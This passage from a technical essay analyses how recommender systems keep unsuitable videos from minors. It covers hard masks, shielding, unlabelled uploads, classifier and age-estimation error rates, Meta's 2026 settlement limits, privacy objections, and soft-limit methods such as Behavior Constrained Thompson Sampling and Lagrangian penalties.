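To enforce a cap of two melancholy videos in any ten, the mask must depend on which videos the user was shown recently. The system keeps a flag for each of the last nine videos, 1 for melancholy and 0 for anything else. When two of the flags are 1, the mask removes every melancholy candidate. The flags are part of the context, so the guarantee still holds. X has a basic version of this in a filter that removes posts it has already served in the same session, so each post appears at most once per session.

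Counters are easy to get wrong. Suppose the app prepares ten videos at a time and checks them all against the count at the start of the batch. If the count is zero, all ten can be melancholy. The system has to update the flags after it fills each place, even though the child has not yet seen the video. It also has to share them between devices and keep them when the app closes, or the child can reset the cap by switching devices or restarting the app.

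Robotics and control researchers have worked on the same problem under the name "shielding". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds of shield. One is placed before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions, as a mask does, and the other is placed after the learner and replaces only its unsafe choices.

Shields also account for what may follow a choice. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe only if some strategy can keep the system safe from then on, whatever its surroundings do. Suppose a playlist's first two episodes suit a 13-year-old, the third has an 18 rating, and autoplay cannot stop mid-playlist. A mask that checks one video at a time would permit the first episode, but a shield would block it because the recommender could not then prevent the third from playing.

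Simple caps don't need this foresight. As long as the app always has a cartoon that counts towards no cap, it can never get trapped, and checking one step at a time protects as well as a full shield. One-step checks are useful because the number of states grows quickly. Nine flags with at most two 1s can occur in 46 ways. With separate caps on five themes, and videos that may count towards several, there are 46⁵ combinations, or about 206 million. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its shield once, before training, for small grid worlds with hazards such as lava and a pursuing adversary. Doing the same for a feed with many caps would be laborious, whereas a live mask only has to check five counters.

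### New uploads that nobody has labelled

The unlabelled upload in the 13-year-old's feed might be the best permitted item or a second horror clip. A platform can hold such videos back from minors until someone reviews them, try them on adults first, or show them to minors if a classifier gives them a low risk score.

Holding back every upload until it has been reviewed gives the strongest protection. Snap's *Content Rules and Moderation Guide* describes this approach for Lenses, the camera effects that people submit to Snapchat. Every submission goes through a metadata check, automated testing and a content review before it goes live. Applying human review to all video would be far more expensive. If an app received a million uploads a day and one reviewer could clear 500, it would need 2,000 reviewers working each day. Creators would also have to wait, which matters little for a cartoon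 but can ruin a clip about last night's match. In the running example, a review that takes 200 rounds loses 20 watches if the upload turns out to be harmless.

A narrower rule holds back only videos that already look suspicious. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms stop recommending possibly illegal material until someone has reviewed it. Murray (2026) told the UK Parliament on 16 November, in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, that the amended codes would protect children from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds while it is being assessed. The amendments face 40 days of parliamentary scrutiny and take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they were not in force in early December. They would not hold back an upload that shows no signs of illegality, even if it is unsuitable for a child.

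Trying uploads on adults first fits how platforms already distribute new videos. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a "traffic pool" in which a new item goes to about 100 trial viewers, then to about 500 if it does better than similar items, and so on (the numbers are illustrative). Adult viewing measures how appealing a video is, but is weak evidence of whether it suits a child. Complaints help only a little. Suppose one adult in 1,000 would report a given video as unsuitable for children. There is then a 90% chance that nobody has reported it after 100 viewers, and a 55% chance after 600.

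Adult trials are also unfair to people who make videos for children. A good cartoon may bore its first 100 adult viewers and never reach children. Some systems would need changes before they could show new videos to adults first. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a method at Meta that sends a new video to the creator's social connections and then to similar users. The method raised the distribution of new videos by 36%, but if the creator is 13, many of the first viewers are probably about 13 too. TikTok avoids part of this problem by keeping videos by creators under 16 out of its main feed, but this denies those creators a wider audience.

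The quickest option is to release videos before review if their risk score is low, but even a low error rate adds up at scale. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 such uploads a day, each with a 2% chance of being unsuitable, and shows each one to 100 minors before review. About 200 of the uploads will be unsuitable, so minors will be shown unsuitable videos about 20,000 times a day. The mask still blocks every video whose score is too high, but it doesn't block unsuitable videos with low scores.

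Uploaders can also influence software that judges a video by its presentation. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, showed that editing a new video's packaging could raise its rank by 32 percentile points among unrelated audiences. A model that used only the body of the video ranked new items best. They studied appeal, but a suitability classifier that relies on covers and titles would presumably have the same weakness. Checking a few frames may not be enough either, since Global Witness found pornographic footage embedded in innocent videos.

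For pornography and similar material, holding uploads back for review is the only defensible option, because the alternatives all allow some exposure so that videos can appear sooner. Adult trials can still keep the review manageable by letting reviewers start with the videos that adults like and postpone the many that attract no interest, as long as some reviewing time goes to videos made for children. For milder categories, a low score followed by prompt review is reasonable, because showing one video by mistake does little harm. Creators would suffer less under any of these rules if they knew the result in advance, and Engadget's *TikTok 'content check' tells creators if their videos will be blocked* describes a test of a tool that flags possible problems before posting.

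### Why wrong blocks go uncorrected

Mistakes in the mask tend to last because the learner gets no feedback on masked items. If a classifier wrongly scores a recovery story as harmful, minors never see it, so their responses can't show that the score was wrong. Wrongly permitted videos do generate some complaints, so a platform that corrects only reported mistakes will tend to make its filter stricter over time.

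The same gap appears wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker can observe. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a lender, which learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes an older remedy called "apple tasting", which randomly accepts some cases that would otherwise be rejected, and does so less often over time. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) presents a method that explores in every round but limits wrong acceptances, because accepting everyone at the start produces too many.

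A lender can check its rejections by approving a random sample of rejected applicants, because it can absorb a few bad loans. Doing the same in a children's feed would mean showing children videos that the filter flagged as unsuitable, so human reviewers should check the random sample instead.

Suppose the mask has blocked 100,000 videos, and reviewers examine 400 of them at random and find that 60 were harmless. The estimated share of wrong blocks is 15%, with a margin of error of

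1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Somewhere between 11,500 and 18,500 videos are probably blocked by mistake, and the reviewers have released only 60. To free the rest, the platform has to retrain the classifier on the sample or change its threshold. Appeals from creators cannot replace the sample, because they come only from people who notice the block and take the trouble to object.

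Reviewers can sample more heavily where the classifier is least certain if they correct for it afterwards. If they check one in ten videos just above the threshold and one in 1,000 of those with very high scores, each mistake they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

After a video is unblocked, the learner still lacks the data it missed during the block. It may have data on how adults respond to the video but none for 13-year-olds, so it treats the video as new for them. A learner that uses optimism would then show it to them at once, which is one more reason to have people review a video before unblocking it.

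### When nothing is left to show

A strict mask will sometimes remove every candidate. This is most likely in small languages, where few videos have been reviewed, and in searches for forbidden topics. The same problem arises in self-driving research. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that masks unsafe lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. It avoided all collisions on a set of recorded motorway traffic. A feed is easier to make safe than a car because it can stop recommending videos when no permitted ones remain.

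The cleanest way to ensure that the permitted list is never empty is to add a "show nothing" action with a reward of 0 and never mask it. Before choosing that action, the app can offer reviewed videos for the user's age group, subject to the same caps as everything else. It should not relax the limit to let a video through.

A common way to program a mask can also relax the limit by accident. It replaces each forbidden item's score with a very large negative number, such as minus one billion. This works as long as at least one permitted item remains. If all four videos in the example are forbidden, they all have the same score, so the softmax gives each a probability of 25% and the horror clip can be shown again.

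An app update can also remove a fallback. TikTok used to answer searches for "tobacco" and "juul" with educational information about substance use, followed by a curated feed about mental health. Fortune (2023) found that in version 29.6 of the app, tobacco-related searches returned users' own videos instead, including one of a man demonstrating how to inhale from a vape pen. A platform can catch such failures by running the forbidden searches from a test account with a minor's age before each release.

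## Errors in judging the content and the viewer's age

A mask is guaranteed to block forbidden items only if the content labels and viewers' ages are correct, and large platforms usually have to rely on software to predict both. If a classifier scores the horror clip as harmless, or an age check mistakes the 13-year-old for an adult, the mask will let the clip through.

### How small error rates add up

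A classifier makes a false negative when it passes an unsuitable item, and a false positive when it flags a suitable one. Lowering the threshold on the classifier's risk score catches more unsuitable items but also blocks more harmless ones, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

Suppose 2% of the items in a library are unsuitable for a 13-year-old, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 2% of the suitable ones. Out of 10,000 items, the results are:

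| | Blocked | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Suitable | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |

About 1 permitted item in 960 is unsuitable. A child who sees 200 videos a day would see an unsuitable one roughly every five days if the ranker picked permitted items at random. About half of the blocked items, 196 out of 386, are suitable.

In practice the ranker favours items that people watch, and the items that a classifier misses may be among the most watched. (The horror clip has three times the watch rate of the cartoon.) Let p be the share of items that are unsuitable, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of suitable items that it wrongly blocks. If the ranker picks each missed item k times as often as a suitable one, the unsuitable share of the feed is

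k·p(1 − r) / [k·p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With k = 1, this is the 1 in 960 from the table. With k = 10, it is about 1 in 97, so the child sees two unsuitable videos a day instead of one every five days. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a platform can't work out how safe a feed is from the classifier's test results alone. It also has to check samples of what children were shown.

Accuracy, the share of items a classifier judges correctly, is a poor measure of performance when unsuitable items are rare. The classifier in the table is 97.9% accurate, while one that approved every item would be 98% accurate.

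A stricter threshold might catch 99% of the unsuitable items but block 10% of the suitable ones. With random picks, the child would then see an unsuitable video roughly once every 22 days, or roughly every two days with k = 10. However, 83% of the blocked items would be suitable. Blocking that many suitable items is probably justified for pornography but not for videos about mental health.

### Judging videos by their metadata

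Error rates in recent tests on real videos are mostly much higher than these. Early classifiers relied heavily on metadata such as a video's title, tags and view count. *Samba* (Binh, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) added subtitles to the metadata to identify YouTube videos unsuitable for young children.

Automatically generated subtitles introduce further errors. Ramesh and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *‘Beach’ to ‘Bitch’*, found that well-known speech recognition systems inserted unsuitable words into transcripts of YouTube Kids videos, often with high confidence. A classifier that reads such a transcript could block a harmless video about the beach.

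For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, de Water (2025), in *Keep It PG or Let It Go?*, tested how well metadata alone could identify suitable videos for children aged one to five. The data came from an existing collection of YouTube videos with four labels:

- suitable, for videos made for young children
- irrelevant, for harmless videos made for other audiences
- restricted, for videos with mature themes
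- disturbing, for videos that imitate children's content but contain frightening or abusive material

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its accuracy was 64% in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) but fell to 49% on a separate set of unseen videos. It detected 37% of the disturbing videos and none of the restricted ones, and only 43% of the videos it labelled suitable were suitable. Disturbing videos are hard to detect from metadata because their makers copy the titles and characters of real children's programmes. They also tended to get more views than suitable videos, which is a reason to take values of k above 1 seriously.

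De Water then used the predictions to reorder YouTube's own lists of related videos. Videos classified as suitable or irrelevant got a positive score, and those classified as restricted or disturbing got a negative one. Both scores were multiplied by the classifier's confidence. Videos with no data scored zero. Other versions used the video's category, its view count, or both combined with the classifier's score.

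The share of lists with a suitable video in first place rose from 14% to as much as 62%. The share with a restricted or disturbing video in first place also rose, from 9% to 27–31%, depending on the version. That is a serious side effect because young children tend to click one of the first two results.

Both shares could rise because videos without data held about 74% of first places before the reordering and almost none afterwards. Among lists whose first video had a label, the suitable share rose only from about 54% to 62% under the best combined version, and the unsuitable share fell from about 35% to 28%. This comparison is rough, since lists that began with a labelled video may not be typical, but it suggests that the method made a modest improvement, much smaller than the jump from 14% to 62%. Because the method moves videos up when the classifier is confident, it also moves the classifier's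 most confident mistakes to the top.

### Models that watch the video

Multimodal models can process images and text, and in some cases sound, so they can examine the video itself. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared four such models on 300 TikTok videos from France, Italy and Sweden. Two native speakers in each country labelled the videos using 13 categories of harm based on TikTok's own rules, and settled disagreements by discussion.

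Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given eight still frames, the caption and a transcript, performed best. Of the 290 videos with usable results, people had judged 100 harmful, and the model missed 48 of them. It also flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. If a platform used a mask with these error rates on the library in the example, about 1 in 90 permitted videos would be unsuitable. The child would see about two unsuitable videos a day with random picks and about 20 with k = 10.

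The model caught 60% of the harmful Italian videos but only 33% of the French ones. Each country had only about 100 test videos, so the gap may partly be chance. In a larger sample, the language model's safety filter prevented it from processing about 1.1% of videos, which tended to include the most explicit material. A mask should block these videos, because treating a missing verdict as safe would let through some of the worst items.

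Before discussion, the two human judges agreed on only 80% of videos. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.54 between the two judges and 0.42 between the best model and the judges' final labels. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore on videos that reasonable people judge differently. Better models will not remove these errors, though more precise category definitions might.

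The analysis cost about $50 for more than 10,000 verdicts, or roughly half a cent each. At that price, a platform could check a million uploads a day for about $5,000 a day. A model this unreliable should not clear videos for children by itself, but it could help human reviewers decide which to look at first.

AI-generated videos create further problems, such as bodies that change shape or dangerous stunts that seem to have no consequences. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. Three experts in child education labelled the risks to children aged three to six, using six broad categories and 26 narrower ones.

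The researchers scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 0.75 on the broad categories and 0.50 on the narrow ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.59 and 0.39. A model can detect that a video is risky but assign the wrong label, so these scores don't measure how often models miss risky videos altogether.

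Mi and colleagues also built a system in which one software agent generates questions about a video, a second searches 64 frames for answers, and a third checks whether the evidence is sufficient. This raised a small open model's score on the broad categories from 0.42 to 0.70. The system still missed a brief cue and misclassified a cartoon pig's stiff movements as abnormal behaviour.

Any method that samples frames can miss brief cues. In a one-minute video, eight evenly spaced frames are about 7.5 seconds apart, so a three-second shot of pornography at a random point has only about a 40% chance of being sampled. With 64 frames, the gap is under a second. Processing more frames takes more compute, but an uploader who knows the sampling rate can hide content in long gaps.

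Accuracy also varies with the task in other tests. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a filter that screens an image in about an eighth of a second and was right on 81.4% of 1,054 images in a test on sexual content. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) used 50 YouTube videos whose unsafe content was hidden or subtle. The best model correctly identified and described the danger in 52% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 8%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested and would probably do better. A platform still needs to test its own model on its own videos, with enough examples from each language and age group to expose differences like the one between France and Italy.

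### Working out who is watching

Age assurance covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A platform can ask for a date of birth, infer age from behaviour, estimate it from a face or check an identity document.

A declared age is easy to collect and easy to falsify. Facebook and Instagram long relied on the date of birth people entered at sign-up. Under such a system, the mask applies to the 13-year-old in the example only if they enter their real date of birth.

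Software can infer a user's age from patterns in the account's history, contacts and activity, without the user having to provide anything. Some of these patterns are strong evidence. For example, EFF (2026), a US digital-rights group, suggests that Meta might treat someone as an adult if their Facebook account is more than 18 years old. Viewing history is weaker evidence, and in a recommender it is partly circular, because if the app mistakes a child for an adult and shows the child adult videos, the child's history starts to resemble an adult's.

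Facial estimation infers age from a selfie or short video and does not require a name. Documents give an exact date of birth if they are genuine and belong to the user. However, they reveal the user's identity, and many 13-year-olds have no photo ID.

NIST, the US standards institute, runs a continuing public test of facial age estimation. Its 2014 report put the average error of the best algorithm at 4.3 years. In the current programme's first results, published in May 2024, average errors in the child-safety test ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

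A false positive in an age test is a person the software wrongly places in the group that gets access, such as a child it mistakes for an adult. This is the dangerous error in judging age, while in judging content it is the false negative.

Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives results from October 2024 for the boundary at 13. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for people aged 13 to 16, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in that group. The rate for 12-year-olds alone is presumably higher, since eight-year-olds are much easier to tell from teenagers.

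The same algorithm placed only 57% of those aged 13 to 16 in the correct age group. It judged some of the other 43% to be under 13 and the rest to be over 16. Facial age estimation alone cannot support a rule that depends on whether somebody is 15 or 16.

The usual solution for an age limit of 18 is a safety margin. Under "Challenge 25", the software must estimate that a person is at least 25 before it accepts them as an adult. Adults who look younger than 25 have to prove their age in another way. In May 2024, the share of minors who passed the Challenge 25 test ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on one set of images. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

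Errors also vary by sex and region of birth, and NIST reports these differences for each algorithm. In February 2026, an algorithm from the US company ROC had the lowest average error of any entry for women from West Africa, at 2.9 years. Its error for men from the region was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. An algorithm can therefore meet an overall error limit and still have a higher error rate for some groups of children.

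A simple calculation shows why the margin matters. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with an average error of 1.88 years for everyone:

| Estimated age needed to count as an adult | Ages 13–15 taken for adults | Ages 16–17 taken for adults | Ages 18–19 taken for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8% | 34% | 34% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% | 66% |

Raising the cut-off by two years protects most of the teenagers but wrongly judges two-thirds of the youngest adults to be too young. The bell curve probably understates the software's errors, because under it hardly any 17-year-olds would pass for 25, yet the best algorithm in the 2026 results still let 1.7% of minors through.

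### The accuracy limits in Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled a case over teenagers' safety with the attorneys general of most US states. A federal judge signed the judgment on 26 August and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Among its terms are limits on how often age assurance on Facebook and Instagram may take a minor for an adult:

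| Method | Deadline | Ages 16–17 | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own | August 2027 | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own | August 2028 | 10% | 5% |

Meta's own methods have looser limits, unless they work the same way as a commercial method, in which case the commercial limits apply. In the bell-curve example, a cut-off of 18 would fail every limit in the table. A cut-off of 20 would meet them all except the 10% limit for ages 16 to 17, which it would narrowly miss.

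The limits do not count errors caused by circumvention, such as a teenager getting through by holding up an older brother's face. Meta must take separate steps against such tricks, including capping the number of attempts. Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing even without trickery. If a 17-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 27%. The true figure is probably lower because results for the same face will tend to agree.

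EFF points out that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may misclassify as minors. Those adults have a right to appeal, but Meta has a clear incentive to choose a high cut-off and rely on appeals to correct the errors.

A recommender system needs a default for users whose age is missing, just as it does for content whose rating is missing. Once a new account is 14 days old, Meta must generally treat its user as a teenager until an age check shows otherwise, whatever age the user has stated. The protections differ somewhat for users who say they are adults.

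Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said the agreement would test how well age estimation performs (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will examine Meta's compliance, but the states may have to keep its reports confidential, so parents may never see the measured error rates.

Even the strictest limit leaves some children badly exposed. Suppose 1,000 children aged 13 to 15 each see 200 videos a day, with the content error rates from the first example. At the 3% limit, the system applies the mask to 970 of them but misjudges the age of the other 30, who get a feed without it. If the system picks videos at random, the 970 see about 200 unsuitable videos a day between them, and the 30 see about 120. So 3% of the children see more than a third of the unsuitable videos shown. At a 7% limit, the misjudged children would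 see more than half.

Content errors are spread across all the children, while an age error affects the same child every day until somebody corrects it. Improving the content classifier would not help the 30 children, because no mask applies to them. Meta must monitor accounts for signs that somebody has got around the age check. If it judges that a user is likely to be a teenager, that user must pass another check or accept a teenager's account.

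### The privacy objection

A platform has to assess every user's age to find the minors. EFF argues that this threatens anonymity for all users, and that adults get no privacy protection in return. A leak of face images or identity documents would also do lasting harm, because people cannot change their face or date of birth the way they change a password.

The settlement requires Meta and its vendors to delete data collected solely for age checks. They may keep it only for as long as they need it to determine a user's age, and must then queue it for deletion at once. EFF objects that the deletion itself need only happen within a "reasonable" time, which the settlement does not define. Meta may also keep some metadata longer to detect circumvention, and the required industry-standard security cannot rule out a breach.

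Another reply is that, to choose the right mask, a recommender needs to know only whether the user is under 13, a teenager or an adult. An outside company could check the user's face or a document, send the platform only the age group and delete everything else. This would keep the sensitive data away from the platform, but users would have to trust the outside company.

Neither reply fully answers the objection to continuous monitoring. A system that looks for teenagers using adult accounts has to keep analysing how adults behave. Children lose privacy too, because Meta is allowed to keep data about users under 13 to train and test the model that detects them, though not to use it for advertising or to optimise its algorithms. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* notes that the states gave up their child-privacy claims over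 the data this model needs.

The objection applies most strongly to checking everyone to the same standard. A platform could give every user the teenage mask by default and require proof of age only when they ask for adult material. Most adults who watch football clips and cartoons would never have to show their face or a passport. A child could still get around the check, but entering a false date of birth would no longer be enough.

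## Soft limits: weighing safety against reward

A mask removes an unsuitable item however popular it might be, whereas a soft limit only lowers its score, so the item can still be recommended if its predicted reward is high enough. Soft limits fit easily into systems that already rank items by adding up several predictions. X's published code, for example, scores each post by a weighted sum of the user's likely reactions. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, predicted likes and replies raise the score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it. A post that a user might well report can therefore still top the feed if the same user is likely enough to reply to it.

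### The weighted sum

Let r̂(a) be the predicted reward of item a, and let p̂(a) be its predicted permissibility, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely it is that this user may see the item. A weight σ between 0 and 1 combines them:

score(a) = σ · r̂(a) + (1 − σ) · p̂(a)

At σ = 0 only permissibility counts, and at σ = 1 only reward does. Suppose a classifier gives the horror clip a permissibility of 0.10 and the cartoon 0.90. With the watch rates from the 13-year-old's feed, the scores are:

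- horror clip: 0.90σ + 0.10(1 − σ) = 0.10 + 0.80σ
- cartoon: 0.30σ + 0.90(1 − σ) = 0.90 − 0.60σ

Leaving the unlabelled upload aside, the horror clip wins once σ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

The weight σ sets how much reward is needed to offset a loss of permissibility. At σ = 0.5, one point of reward offsets one point of permissibility, and the cartoon wins because the horror clip's watch rate is 0.60 higher but its permissibility is 0.80 lower. Changing the units of reward therefore changes the limit. If the platform starts to count minutes watched, and the horror clip averages nine minutes against the cartoon's three, the gain is 6 instead of 0.60, and the horror clip wins at any σ above about 0.12. A platform that kept σ at 0.5 would begin showing the child horror.

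### Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning algorithm built around this weighted sum. The paper gives the full account of a film recommender that the same four researchers, then all at IBM, demonstrated in 2018. VentureBeat reported at the time that the demonstration gave parents a slider for balancing their principles against the child's preferences. Nicholas Mattei, one of the researchers, said that people cannot always write down every rule they want a machine to follow, so the system learns the rules from examples.

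The algorithm describes each context as a list of numbers, c, and assumes that the expected reward of action k is a weighted total of those numbers, μₖ·c. It keeps a second set of weights, μᵉₖ, for permissibility. In the teaching phase, which lasts N rounds, it does the following:

1. It receives a context from the teacher, for example a parent.
2. It picks an action, either by Thompson sampling or at random.
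3. It receives a 1 from the teacher if the action is allowed and a 0 if not.
4. It updates its permissibility weights for that action.

The live phase then runs for T rounds:

1. The learner observes the context c.
2. For every action, it draws one set of reward weights and one set of permissibility weights from bell curves around its current estimates. The curves are wider where it has less data.
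3. It chooses the action with the largest value of σ · (drawn reward) + (1 − σ) · (drawn permissibility).
4. It observes the reward and updates the reward weights only.

The learner gets no feedback on violations in the live phase, because the parent is not there to judge every film. Its permissibility estimates therefore don't improve after teaching, and the spread of the random draws around them doesn't narrow.

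This matters even when σ is on the safe side of the threshold. At σ = 0.5, the horror clip scores 0.50 and the cartoon 0.60. If the reward estimates have settled but each permissibility draw still has a standard deviation of 0.1, the horror clip beats the cartoon in about 8% of rounds, however long the system runs. Drawing permissibility at random is pointless when nobody reports whether the clip was permissible, because the system learns nothing from it. Using the central estimate of permissibility in the live phase would avoid these violations, provided the estimate was right.

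### What the regret bounds cover

The first theorem in the paper compares the learner with the policy that earns the most reward, whether or not that policy obeys the limit. With high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most

σ · A · √(T^(1+z)) · ln T + (1 − σ) · B · T

where z is a constant between 0 and 1, and A and B collect quantities that do not depend on T. The first term grows more slowly than T, but the second grows in proportion to T for any σ below 1.

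A linear term is unavoidable for a learner that protects the child. Withholding the horror clip costs 0.60 watches per round by this comparison, and the loss never stops. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the usual bound returns if the permitted policy and the reward-maximising policy are close to each other. (Their printed formula for B adds the two sets of weights, where this reading needs the difference between them.)

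Their second theorem uses a different benchmark, the policy that maximises a weighted sum with some ideal weight σ*. Regret against it grows more slowly than T. However, if σ* is 0.6, the benchmark policy shows the horror clip to the child. Neither theorem bounds the number of violations, so the only evidence that the method is safe comes from experiments.

### The film experiment

The first experiment used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and predicted the missing ratings. The data contained no ages, so they assigned each user an age band at random, in line with the US census. They also invented the rule, a table of the genres each age band could see. A film with several genres was forbidden to an age band if any of its genres was forbidden to that band.

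The learner was taught on 200 of the films and then ran for 50,000 live rounds on the others. These are the average numbers of violations over five runs, after 50,000 teaching examples:

| Setting | Thompson sampling chose the examples | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with the exact rule | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 322 | 1 |
| σ = 0.25 | 349 | 7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 525 | 200 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,198 | 2,582 |
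| σ = 1 | 23,390 | 27,541 |

At σ = 0.5 the learner broke the rule in about 1% of rounds or fewer, versus roughly half when it ignored the rule. Ignoring the rule raised the average reward per round by only about 0.04 compared with using the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1.

At low values of σ, randomly chosen examples taught the rule much better than examples chosen by Thompson sampling. With σ = 0, violations fell from 177 after 5,000 random examples to none after 100,000. With Thompson sampling, there were 787 violations after 5,000 examples and still 489 after 100,000. This surprised the researchers, but it is probably because Thompson sampling favours actions that earn a 1, which in the teaching phase means allowed actions. It therefore soon stops selecting actions it predicts are forbidden, and learns less about them. At σ = 0.75 random examples gave no advantage, because a learner that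 puts most of its weight on reward will break even a rule it has learned well.

The results also show less about how much reward the method gives up than the paper suggests. The paper's text states that, with 100,000 random examples and σ = 0.25, the learner made no violations and received more reward than the mask, but the table lists 4.6 violations. Average regret was 0.222 for the learner and 0.229 for the mask. However, the mask's regret varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across rows, even though the mask uses no teaching examples, so the difference of 0.007 is well within the noise.

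The notation also seems inconsistent. During teaching, the signal is 1 for an allowed action, and the algorithm favors higher values. But the definition of total violations adds up what appears to be the same signal, which would count allowed actions as violations. The tables make sense only if the total counts forbidden actions.

A more important limitation is that the users are the arms in this experiment. In each round a film arrives, and the learner chooses which of the 100 users sees it. It can keep a horror film away from a 13-year-old by giving it to an adult, so it needs to find only one suitable viewer in 100. In a real feed, the viewer is fixed and the learner must choose the film. Because the users are arms, the learner also keeps separate weights for each one, and 50,000 random examples come to about 500 judgments per user. Few parents would supply that many, and a child who joined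 later would start with none.

The experiment also did not test an obvious alternative, in which a platform learns permissibility from the same examples, removes every item below a threshold, and lets the learner maximise reward among the rest. After random teaching, the σ = 0 learner, which relied only on its permissibility estimates, broke the rule once in 50,000 rounds. Filtering items with those estimates might therefore have led to nearly as few violations without sacrificing the reward that this learner lost by ignoring ratings.

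### The warfarin experiment

The second experiment tested dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each context used 39 features to describe a patient, and the actions were a low, medium or high dose. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two invented features at random and a fourth action, "no dose". The rule forbade giving any dose to a patient who had both invented features. The learner earned a reward only for the medically correct dose, so obeying the rule always meant giving up a possible reward.

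Over 20,000 live rounds, after 50,000 teaching examples, the average violations were:

| Setting | Thompson sampling chose the examples | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 93 | 136 |
| σ = 0.25 | 2,705 | 183 |
| σ = 0.5 | 4,941 | 4,173 |
| σ = 1 | 5,142 | 5,111 |

The paper's text gives different figures from its tables, with 1,500 violations at σ = 0.25 and nearly 20,000 for the other settings. The tables are more plausible, because only patients with both invented features could produce a violation. If half the patients had each feature, independently of the other, about 5,000 of the 20,000 would have had both.

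With Thompson-chosen examples, σ = 0.5 prevented about 98% of the violations in the film experiment but only 4% in the warfarin experiment. In the film experiment, the learner could earn a good reward without breaking the rule, but for the affected warfarin patients it could earn a reward only by breaking the rule. The 13-year-old's feed is closer to the warfarin case, because where the horror clip is forbidden, it is also three times as watchable as anything known to be suitable. A parent who moves a slider to the middle can't tell which of these situations the child is in.

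Francesca Rossi, who led the team, told VentureBeat that the method handled single recommendations and that the group planned to extend it to sequences of actions. The extension would cover harms from repetition, such as a long run of melancholy videos. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) studied how to learn constraints for sequences of actions.

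### Penalties that adjust themselves

Engineers often write a soft limit as a penalty. If ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of an item, the score is

score(a) = r̂(a) − λ · ĉ(a)

This is the weighted sum in another form. If the cost is 1 minus the permissibility, a weight σ corresponds to a penalty of λ = (1 − σ)/σ, so the threshold of 4/7 becomes λ = 0.75. If the platform is certain about its labels, the horror clip has a cost of 1 and the cartoon has a cost of 0. The cartoon then scores higher once λ exceeds 0.60, the difference between their watch rates.

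Choosing λ by hand requires knowing that difference in advance. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts λ, called the multiplier, while the system runs. If τ is the highest average cost that the platform will accept, the update after each round is

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η · (c(aₜ) − τ))

where η sets the size of the step. The penalty rises after a violation and drifts down after a safe round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the limit.

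Suppose the learner already knows the watch rates, τ is 0.03, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The feed then develops like this:

| Rounds | What the child sees | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Horror clip every time | 0.679 |
| 8–34 | Cartoon every time | 0.598 |
| 35 | Horror clip | 0.695 |
| 36–67 | Cartoon every time | 0.599 |
| 68 | Horror clip | 0.696 |

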